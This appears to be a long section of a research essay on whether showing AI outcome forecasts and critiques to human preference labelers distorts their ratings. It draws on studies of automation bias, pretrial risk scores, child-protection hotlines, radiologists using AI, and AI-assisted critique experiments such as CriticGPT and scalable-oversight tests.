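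People can also find an adviser convincing without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to give to charity after talking to a language model, a person or nobody. They judged the model more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the three groups gave similar amounts. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 every time. A donation depends largely on a person's values, so this result may not apply to factual forecasts, but it suggests that a labeler's trust in a forecaster is a poor measure of the forecaster's influence.

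### Errors of omission and commission

Automation researchers distinguish errors of commission, where people follow a machine's wrong output despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. *Automation*, Skitka's late-1990s report for NASA, describes a simulated flight task that measured both. Eighty students kept a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press.

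The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They knew that the gauges and the map were always correct and that the aid was not. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was about 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

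Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. But these averages don't show that the aid also changed which events students got wrong. It led them to miss more of the six unannounced events, which unaided students rarely missed.

In labeling, an error of commission would be marking down a software patch because of a forecast that it will crash the billing run, even though the code plainly handles that case. An error of omission would be approving a patch that exposes customer data because the forecast covered only speed and cost. The weighted average describes only the first kind of error, because a missing warning gives the labeler no number to overweight. Omissions are also harder to find afterwards, since the resulting label looks like any other approval.

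Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Adding another crew member, showing the word "Verify" with each instruction, or telling students in training that they must verify did not reduce omission or commission errors. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but had no effect on omissions. Telling labelers to check every forecast may therefore achieve little.

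*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't remove it, and that it appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Labelers who have to read two long answers, check facts and meet a quota are likely to be in that position.

### When a model suggests the label

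Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators agreed much more often after seeing GPT-4's suggestions, which were presented in three ways. One group saw a list of suggested themes, a second saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a third saw the suggested answers already highlighted. A majority supported the suggestions about equally often in all three groups, so disclosing the source did little to reduce their influence on the labels. Annotators were unanimous most often when the answers were highlighted.

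Seeing suggestions didn't make annotators faster. They spent an average of 54 seconds on each item without help, 78 with a list of suggestions and 66 with highlighted answers. The assisted groups probably spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which the unassisted group didn't have to answer.

Annotators given suggestions also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. Their scores on simple test questions mixed into the work did not change significantly. These questions could only detect people who had badly misunderstood the task or stopped paying attention, so they don't show whether the assisted labels were better or worse.

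A second model would have been a poor check on GPT-4's suggestions. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 was 0.62, while neither model's agreement with unassisted annotators was above 0.47.

An annotator can copy a suggested label, but a labeler who sees a forecast still has to judge how good the outcome is. A forecast should therefore influence ratings less, unless it makes the verdict obvious, as "the customer will be delighted" does. The annotators were also crowdworkers on a task with few clear answers, and specialists might hold to their own views more firmly.

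### Judging first, waiting and taking more time

If people copy a machine because thinking takes effort, a display could make them think before it shows the machine's output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and, for each one, had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI recommended a replacement, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

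In the first design, participants made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the AI's recommendation. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the recommendation. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Comparison groups either saw the recommendation immediately or had no AI. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove and how they rated the system from 1 to 5.

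| Measure | No AI | Shown at once | Thinking encouraged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The three designs reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI did far better than people who had to think first. The experiment found no significant differences among the three designs, so it gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait over asking labelers for their own judgment first. The wait would add more than 800 hours of labeling time over 100,000 comparisons.

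Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people who had to think first also rejected more correct recommendations. The averages imply that they were right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its answer at once. At those rates, thinking first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This threshold is rough because it rests on small differences, but a developer with a very accurate forecaster may lose accuracy by making labelers think first.

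People found the more demanding designs more complex but didn't like them significantly less. Those who trusted or liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so labelers' satisfaction with a forecast display is a bad basis for choosing one.

The benefit also depended on how much participants enjoy effortful thinking, which Buçinca and colleagues measured. Thinking first helped both high and low scorers spot the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But only high scorers got significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best substitute. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, and that of low scorers from 3% to 6%.

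Another option is to show the prediction immediately and give people more time to adjust away from it. Rastogi and colleagues had 47 people predict whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI that the researchers described as 85% accurate. The researchers trained participants well enough to notice errors, then reversed a correct prediction in eight of the 36 cases. Participants had to spend 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds on each case. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Their disagreement with the other predictions stayed near 10%, so extra time didn't simply make them more likely to disagree with any prediction.

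In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues tried to give people more time where it would help most, allowing 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. Some participants also saw whether the confidence was low or high. The AI alone was 60% accurate and people alone were 61.9% accurate. The assisted groups scored between 61.0% and 61.9%, so no way of dividing the time made people with the AI more accurate than people without it.

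The groups differed when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. In those cases, people without the AI were right 61.8% of the time. People who saw its prediction and had the same 25 seconds were right only 37.5% of the time, about as often as those who had 17.5 seconds for every case. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when people were also told that the AI's confidence was low. No group saw the confidence without the longer time, so the experiment can't show whether the time added anything to that information. Varying the time without explaining why may have done some harm. Those participants agreed less often with the AI's high-confidence predictions, perhaps because they had begun to distrust it.

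### Measuring the weight

Unlike a delay, a first judgment also lets a developer calculate how much weight the labeler gave the forecast. If $x_0$ is the first estimate, $f$ the forecast and $x_1$ the revised estimate, the weight is

$$w = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{f - x_0}$$

A labeler who goes from 40 to 60 after seeing a forecast of 80 has a weight of 20/40 = 0.5.

The forecast and the rating have to be on the same scale to calculate the weight. In the television example, a labeler who was 95% sure that the cheap set would work rated it 9.2. Suppose the rating falls to 4.8 after a forecast of 40%. With values of 10 for success and −6 for failure, a rating of 4.8 implies a belief of 67.5%. The belief has moved 27.5 of the 55 points toward the forecast, so the weight is again 0.5. Developers usually don't know the labeler's values, so it is simpler to ask for the probability as well as the rating,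 before and after the forecast. A weight of 0.25 would be enough to lower the belief to about 81%, the point at which the labeler switches to the more expensive set. Even the modest weights in the advice experiments could reverse many labels.

Single measurements are unreliable when the forecast is close to the first estimate. A labeler who moves from 78 to 80 after a forecast of 80 gets a weight of 1, though the change may mean nothing. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) deals with this by finding the one weight that best fits all the revisions together:

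$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - x_{0,i})(x_{1,i} - x_{0,i})}{\sum_i (f_i - x_{0,i})^2}$$

Larger gaps have more influence on the fitted weight. If the same labeler also moves 8 points toward a forecast 40 points away, the plain average of the two weights is 0.6, but the fitted weight is 0.20. The study's alternative measure excludes gaps under five units and limits each ratio to between 0 and 1.

An average can also hide differences between labelers. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that experiments typically report a mean weight on advice of about 0.3, which can come from a mixture of strategies. If every labeler moves 30% of the way toward the forecast, every label still contains much independent judgment, but if 30% of labelers copy the forecast and the rest ignore it, the copied labels add nothing to it. A developer can tell these cases apart by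 looking at each labeler's weight.

Some people would change their answer on a second look even without a forecast, so a control group should revise without seeing one. The before-and-after method also measures the weight only for people who judged first. To measure it when the forecast comes first, a developer can follow the wheel experiment and randomly show labelers different forecasts for the same item, such as those from two models that disagree. The weight is the gap between the groups' average estimates divided by the gap between the forecasts.

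None of these measurements shows whether labelers give the forecast too much weight. To find out, the developer needs a set of items with known outcomes to estimate the labelers' errors, the forecaster's errors and the correlation between them. If the right weight is 0.2 and labelers use 0.5, the developer can correct this without retraining them, by keeping their first estimates and having software combine each one with the forecast at a weight of 0.2. In the opening example, this gives 48 instead of 60.

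## Outcome forecasts in courts, child protection and medicine

Many judges, child protection workers and doctors already see a model's prediction when they make decisions. In courts, the prediction is usually a risk score, which estimates the likelihood of a bad event such as a new arrest before trial. The anchoring experiments measured how far a forecast moves people's beliefs. Research in these three fields raises another problem, which is that a forecast may also change how much people care about the outcome it predicts.

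### When a forecast changes priorities

A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial must weigh the risk of a new crime or a missed court date against the defendant's liberty. Supporters of risk scores assume that a score improves the judge's estimate of the risk without changing how the judge weighs it against liberty. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this assumption on 2,140 members of the public. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the others considered applications for government home improvement loans, where the risk of default must be weighed against the aim of helping poorer applicants.

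Half the participants in each setting saw a risk score between 0% and 100%, without a recommendation. Most participants made decisions, while a separate group, a quarter of the participants, estimated the risk in the same cases. Green and Chen used the average of these estimates as the "perceived risk" behind the decisions. They didn't ask anyone for both a decision and an estimate, because asking people to estimate a risk draws their attention to it.

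In the loan setting, showing people the score lowered their average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their estimates more accurate. In Green and Chen's simulation, rejections would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9% if people had weighed risk as before. Actual rejections rose to 23.2%. At a perceived risk of 30%, an applicant's chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it.

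The score affected decisions about defendants differently. If $r$ is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the fitted probability of detention was

$$\sigma(-2.74 + 0.60\,r)\ \text{ without the score}, \qquad \sigma(-3.88 + 0.87\,r)\ \text{ with it}$$

At a perceived risk of 30%, the score reduced the chance of detention from about 28% to 22%. At 60%, it raised the chance from about 70% to 79%. The level of risk at which detention and release were equally likely barely changed, from 46% to 45%, but decisions depended more on perceived risk and less on everything else about the defendant. Green and Chen estimate that this change alone widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points.

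Participants apparently didn't notice the change. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

The experiment is good evidence that better predictions need not lead to better decisions, but weaker evidence about why. People who estimated risks could earn a bonus for accuracy and people who made decisions could not, so the second group may have paid less attention to the score. If their own estimates of default risk stayed near 38%, neglect of the forecast would look like caution in the analysis. The curve for defendants could also be steeper partly because people formed more similar estimates after seeing the same score, which would bring the average closer to what each of them believed. Green and Chen report that their data rule out some other explanations, such as greater confidence in the estimates.

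A change in the labeler's priorities could spoil a preference label even when the forecast is correct and the labeler believes it. Suppose a forecast gives the cheap television an 85% chance of running games smoothly. With the values used earlier (10 if it works, −6 if it fails), the cheap set is worth 7.6 and the expensive one 7. But if reading about the possible failure makes it seem as bad as −20, the cheap set seems worth only 5.5, and the labeler picks the expensive one, which is the wrong answer for this customer.

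A reward model trained on many such labels would learn to reward avoiding the predicted problem more than qualities the forecast left out, such as how the stand looks. A developer who chooses which outcomes to forecast may therefore also be choosing what the policy will be trained to prioritize.

Developers could check for this by copying Green and Chen's design, having one group of labelers predict outcomes and another rate answers. Asking each labeler for a probability before and after showing the forecast, as suggested earlier, is cheaper, but the question may make the predicted event seem more important.

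### Judges who see risk scores

Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores based on a person's age and criminal history. The scores estimate how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, such as releasing the person without payment or requiring cash bail, a deposit they must pay to get out of jail.

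In Dane County, Wisconsin, the court officials who decide on bail saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, the share released without payment fell from 58% to 45%.

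The outcomes the county cared about did not change significantly. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness were also similar. Danser and colleagues give two likely reasons: the scores separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave without bail but not with it.

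Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from 1,891 of these cases to ask whether the PSA reduced mistakes. They count it as a mistake to release someone who then offends, or to require bail from someone who would not have offended if released. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, just as nobody learns how the television a customer didn't buy would have worked. But its probability can be rewritten:

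$$P(\text{bail, would not offend}) = P(\text{would not offend}) - P(\text{released, does not offend})$$

The total error rate is therefore

$$P(\text{released, offends}) - P(\text{released, does not offend}) + P(\text{would not offend})$$

The last term is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same, on average, with and without the PSA. It cancels when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other, and the remaining terms come from people whose behaviour they can observe.

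Agreement with the PSA's recommendations rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, but the error rate stayed the same. Following the recommendations automatically would have led to worse decisions than the humans made, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would not have offended.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from a newer trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from paper files without a hearing. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the human decisions in Dane County but more lenient than those in Utah. When the PSA recommended release without payment, Utah judges ordered it 28% of the time if they saw the recommendation and 20% of the time if they didn't. Overall agreement with the PSA's recommendations rose from about 42% to 48% when judges saw them, about the same gain as in Dane County.

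Judges in both trials saw a recommendation along with the scores, so the trials can't show which of the two moved them.

Judges also have reasons to depart from a score they believe. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing for serious crimes and found that judges deviated systematically from the recommendations, which suggested that they had other objectives. A judge may, for instance, be lenient with a 19-year-old for being young, even though young people reoffend more often. Their 2019 working paper reported longer sentences for people with high scores, shorter ones for people with low scores, and no robust evidence of less reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. According to a talk abstract published by the Harvard Data Science Initiative (HDSI, 2021), the tool did not reduce incarceration overall,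 although judges were explicitly told that this was its purpose.

A labeler who chooses an answer despite an unfavourable forecast may likewise believe the forecast but care more about something else. If a developer treated every such choice as under-reliance on the forecast and trained labelers to follow it, the labels would lose the information about values that they are meant to provide.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such tools have so far changed what judges decide about pretrial release and sentences only a little, if at all. But courts have mostly tested weak forecasting tools. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about a person, so its results are a poor guide to what judges would do with a much more accurate forecast.

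### A forecast for only one of the options

Imai and colleagues criticise risk scores because a typical score, however accurate, predicts only what will happen if the judge does not intervene. The judge also needs to know what will happen after an intervention.

Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new offence if released without payment. Bail would reduce the first defendant's risk to 10% and the second's to 38%. If an offence counts as a loss of 1 and the harm of requiring bail as 0.2, releasing either defendant without payment has an expected loss of 0.4. Requiring bail has an expected loss of 0.3 for the first and 0.58 for the second, so it makes sense only for the first, even though both have the same risk score.

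Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that take account of the outcomes under every available decision. The scores can also include regret, for example over requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. In the Utah data, the estimated difference between judges with and without the PSA risk score grew when both regret and the cost of bail were large. The PSA's estimated effect therefore depended partly on value judgments, which forecasts can't provide.

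For the same reason, labelers need a conditional forecast for each answer, and the forecasts must cover the same kinds of outcome. Otherwise a warning that answer A has a 10% chance of causing harm may lead a labeler to choose answer B, even if B has a 15% chance of causing the same harm.

### Wrong scores on a child protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect. Call workers decide which calls the county should investigate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the county's predictive model, which uses administrative records to estimate the probability that an investigation will end with the child's removal from home.

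For a time, a fault made the system show wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether workers would follow wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, adds that workers drew on experience and outside information to send calls for investigation despite low scores.

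The students in the flight simulation followed most of their aid's wrong instructions, but they had a second task to keep up with. Call workers had a professional duty to assess each call, and callers told them things that were not in the model's records. A labeler who sees only the answer the forecasting model was given has less information to check a forecast against.

The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. A worker who judges mainly by the call itself will depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, even without suspecting an error. This might be good enough for labeling, because the concern there is whether a wrong forecast changes the labeler's choice.

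Even a score that correctly predicted a child's removal from home was an imperfect measure of the danger to the child, because removal also depends on later decisions by officials. Forecasts for labelers can have the same problem if they predict whatever is easiest to record. For example, a customer who is unhappy with a television may still not return it because they have thrown away the box.

### Patients who supply their own values

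Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or programs that explain the options for a treatment or test, usually with the probabilities of good and bad outcomes. *The Meaning of Screening* reports that Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, updated its review of these aids in 2024, pooling 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants.

Decision aids raised people's knowledge by 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They also made people 1.94 times as likely to understand the risks accurately (95% confidence interval 1.64 to 2.34). If 30% of patients would understand the risks accurately without an aid, about 58% would with one. The review found no evidence that the aids caused harm, such as more anxiety or regret.

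People were also more likely to make choices that matched their values when the aid included an exercise for working out what mattered to them. These aids are closer to what a forecast should do for a labeler than anything in the court trials, because they describe what may follow from each option and leave the patient to decide how much pain, time or extra years of life are worth. A developer could try something similar by asking labelers which considerations matter most before showing them a forecast. That might limit the change in priorities that Green and Chen describe, though none of the studies described here tested it on preference labels.

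The success of decision aids is hard to transfer to labeling for two reasons. The aids combine probabilities with plain explanations and other help, so the pooled results don't isolate the effect of the probabilities. Patients also know their own values better than anyone else does, whereas a labeler usually has to guess what a stranger would want.

### Radiologists and overlapping information

A professional who believes a prediction still has to combine it with what they already know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists do this. The AI estimated whether a patient currently had a condition rather than forecasting an outcome, but the radiologists faced the same task of combining a model's probability with their own.

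In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to those predictions but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. A statistical formula that combined the radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of radiologists, so both estimates contained useful information.

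The average hid gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists update their beliefs. In simplified form, for an AI whose probabilities are well calibrated, it is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_1) = 0.88\,\operatorname{logit}(p_0) + 0.26\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(b)\big]$$

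where $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the radiologist's probabilities before and after seeing the AI's prediction, $a$ is the AI's probability, and $b$ is how common the condition is. The weight of 0.26 plays the same role as the exponent in the anchoring section. A radiologist whose evidence was independent of the AI's should give both terms a weight of 1.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts the probability at 5% for one patient, and the AI predicts 30%. If the AI's prediction was based on independent evidence, the correct estimate would be about 17%. If its prediction was based only on a faint shadow that the radiologist had already considered, the correct estimate would still be 5%. The fitted model predicts that the radiologist would settle on about 10% in both cases. Radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight when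 it adds new information, but they also adjust toward it when it adds none, because they treat it as independent evidence.

Labelers and forecasters probably share even more information, since the labeler's belief and the forecast may both be based on little besides the same answer. A labeler may then take the forecast as confirmation of that belief, even though both came from the same confident sentence.

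Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should handle each case, given these habits and the cost of a radiologist's time. Their best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. Even when they assumed that missed diagnoses were extremely costly, the policy involved radiologists in only 51% of cases. Seeing the AI's prediction also slowed radiologists by about 4%.

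This is another reason to collect judgments separately and let software combine them in the predictive part of labeling. The results come from one image-reading system, and the specialists had seen only fifty examples of its output beforehand, so more practice might change the results.

AI assistance improves some medical work. An analysis of 43 clinical trials, reported in Knowable Magazine, found that colonoscopies with AI assistance reveal more polyps than conventional ones. A doctor can immediately check the spot that the AI marks, but nobody can inspect a predicted event before it happens.

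### People with AI compared with either alone

The radiology result fits a broader pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' $g = 0.64$) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$). Hedges' $g$ is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

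If people score 60 on a task, an AI scores 80, and people using the AI score 72, the AI has helped the people, but together they do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Most of those experiments used older AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone ($g = -0.35$). If scores follow a bell curve, the average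 score for people with AI would beat about 70% of scores for people alone, but only about 36% of scores for the better of people alone and AI alone.

Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. People also gained more over working alone when the AI explained its output. These comparisons are exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The results varied widely between experiments, and people checked only a small amount of the AI agents' work. Still, the finding about dividing work supports having the model predict consequences and the labeler judge how good or bad they are, instead of having both judge the whole answer.

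Some labeling schemes don't need to outperform whichever of the labeler and the forecaster predicts better alone. If a developer will use human labels anyway, forecasts are useful if they help labelers do better than they would unaided. But if the forecaster alone predicts better than the labelers, letting them adjust its probabilities will often make those probabilities less accurate.

### How labeling differs from these jobs

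Many labelers are crowdworkers, without the years of training that judges and radiologists have. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Green and Chen also recruited through a crowdwork site, so their participants are more like many labelers than like judges. The change in those participants' priorities may therefore be a better guide to labeling than the hotline workers' resistance to wrong scores. Specialists who label medical or legal answers may behave more like the trained professionals.

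Judges also have a personal reason to take a high risk score seriously. They may face public criticism if they release someone who then commits a violent crime, while needless detention attracts less attention. Labelers rarely face consequences from the advice they approve, but they may follow forecasts for other reasons, perhaps to finish faster or because their employer checks how often they agree with colleagues.

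Feedback on outcomes may matter more than either. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the 2024 meta-analysis, suggests that the meta-analysis's negative result may partly reflect how researchers usually run these experiments. People who see the correct answer after each case can learn how accurate they and the AI are, and how best to combine their own judgment with the AI's. Judges get only partial feedback, because they never see what a detained person would have done if released. Labelers usually get none, but a developer could mix in cases with known outcomes and reveal each outcome after the rating.

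Such practice could improve labelers' beliefs, but it would not necessarily undo a change in their priorities. A labeler who learns that forecasts of failure are accurate doesn't learn how bad a failure is for the customer, and repeatedly seeing failures might even make them seem worse.

A labeler may also see thousands of forecasts in the same format. If the display makes nearly all labelers slightly too cautious, the reward model trained on their ratings will apply that caution to far more answers than they rated.

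## What studies of AI-assisted critique found

Studies of critique assistance resemble labeling more closely than studies of courts or hospitals do, because participants judge what an AI system has written. A model points out flaws in an answer, and a person decides how good the answer is. Later studies replaced critiques with other help, such as quoted evidence or opposing arguments. The researchers usually knew the correct verdict, so they could measure whether the help made people more accurate.

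### Checking a flaw and checking a prediction

Critique assistance relies on flaws being easier to check than to find. A programmer might need an hour to notice that a function never handles an empty list. Once a critic points out the flaw, the programmer can run the function on an empty list in seconds and see whether the critic is right.

A labeler can check only part of a forecast this way. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a patch will crash the nightly billing run and that the company will lose a client as a result. The labeler can test whether the code fails on an empty list and look up whether some customers have no orders, but nobody can look up whether the client will leave. Results on critiques should therefore apply best to the parts of a forecast that rest on present facts.

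*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a person's checks of a claim with two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries it out wrongly. If these are 20% and 10%, a false claim passes one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. For a distant event, the person may only be able to check whether the prediction sounds plausible. If that check passes 90% of false claims, about 73% of them pass three independent checks even when the person makes no mistakes.

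### Critics that find real and invented flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries and showed labelers up to eight of its critiques at a time. Some summaries contained a hard-to-spot flaw that the writer had planted. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

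The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers'. But assisted labelers made more critiques. The reported averages imply that valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

AI help also made labelers harsher, lowering their average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. In RLHF, only the gap between two answers matters, so an equal drop for every answer would do no harm. But a critic that finds more faults in long answers because they contain more text could teach a policy to write short ones. A forecaster that lists only possible harms could have the same effect.

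In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rate critiques of that code. They used these ratings to train CriticGPT, which attaches each comment to a quoted piece of the code. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

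CriticGPT's critiques also contained invented bugs and trivial complaints more often than people's did. Contractors who started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted comments but added them less often, so a problem that CriticGPT missed was likely to be missing from the final review too.

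The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ favors longer critiques. They didn't know which setting would produce the best labels. A forecaster faces the same choice, because a list of ten possible harms is more likely to include the one that happens, but most of the others probably won't.

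McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second labelers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

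These experiments counted the flaws people found but did not train a policy on the assisted labels, which would have been expensive. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent new biases into labels, and that these biases could make the trained policy worse even if labelers catch more bugs.

### Better answers through deference

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people question an unreliable chatbot before answering hard multiple-choice questions. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other set was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which people didn't have time to read in the five minutes allowed per question.

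| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |

These are large gains, but they come from only four people per task and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues excluded the two participants who did best unaided, one from each group of five, because both outscored the chatbot. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which labelers rarely do. With the chatbot's help, participants became much more confident, sometimes too confident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

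*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's.

A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could explain. Suppose people know the answer to 43% of the questions and guess among four options on the rest, which gives the unaided score of 57.2%. If they instead accept the chatbot's answer on the other 57%, and it is right there as often as elsewhere, they score

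$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756$$

This is almost exactly the 75.4% that people with the chatbot achieved. The match is partly luck, since people also have partial knowledge, and long conversations may just be a sign of hard questions. Still, the experiment doesn't show that people caught the chatbot's mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves, which are the ones where labelers most need help.

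Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the story questions, which people could rarely answer from their own knowledge. Participants there used a better method, asking the chatbot for a quote that contained the answer and then checking the quote against the story.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then tested whether people could check a model's answers with online research. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial probability, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

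Participants answered correctly 74% of the time without the suggested research questions and 73% of the time with them. GPT-4 alone was correct 75% of the time, so hours of research did no better than accepting all of its answers. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many took a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

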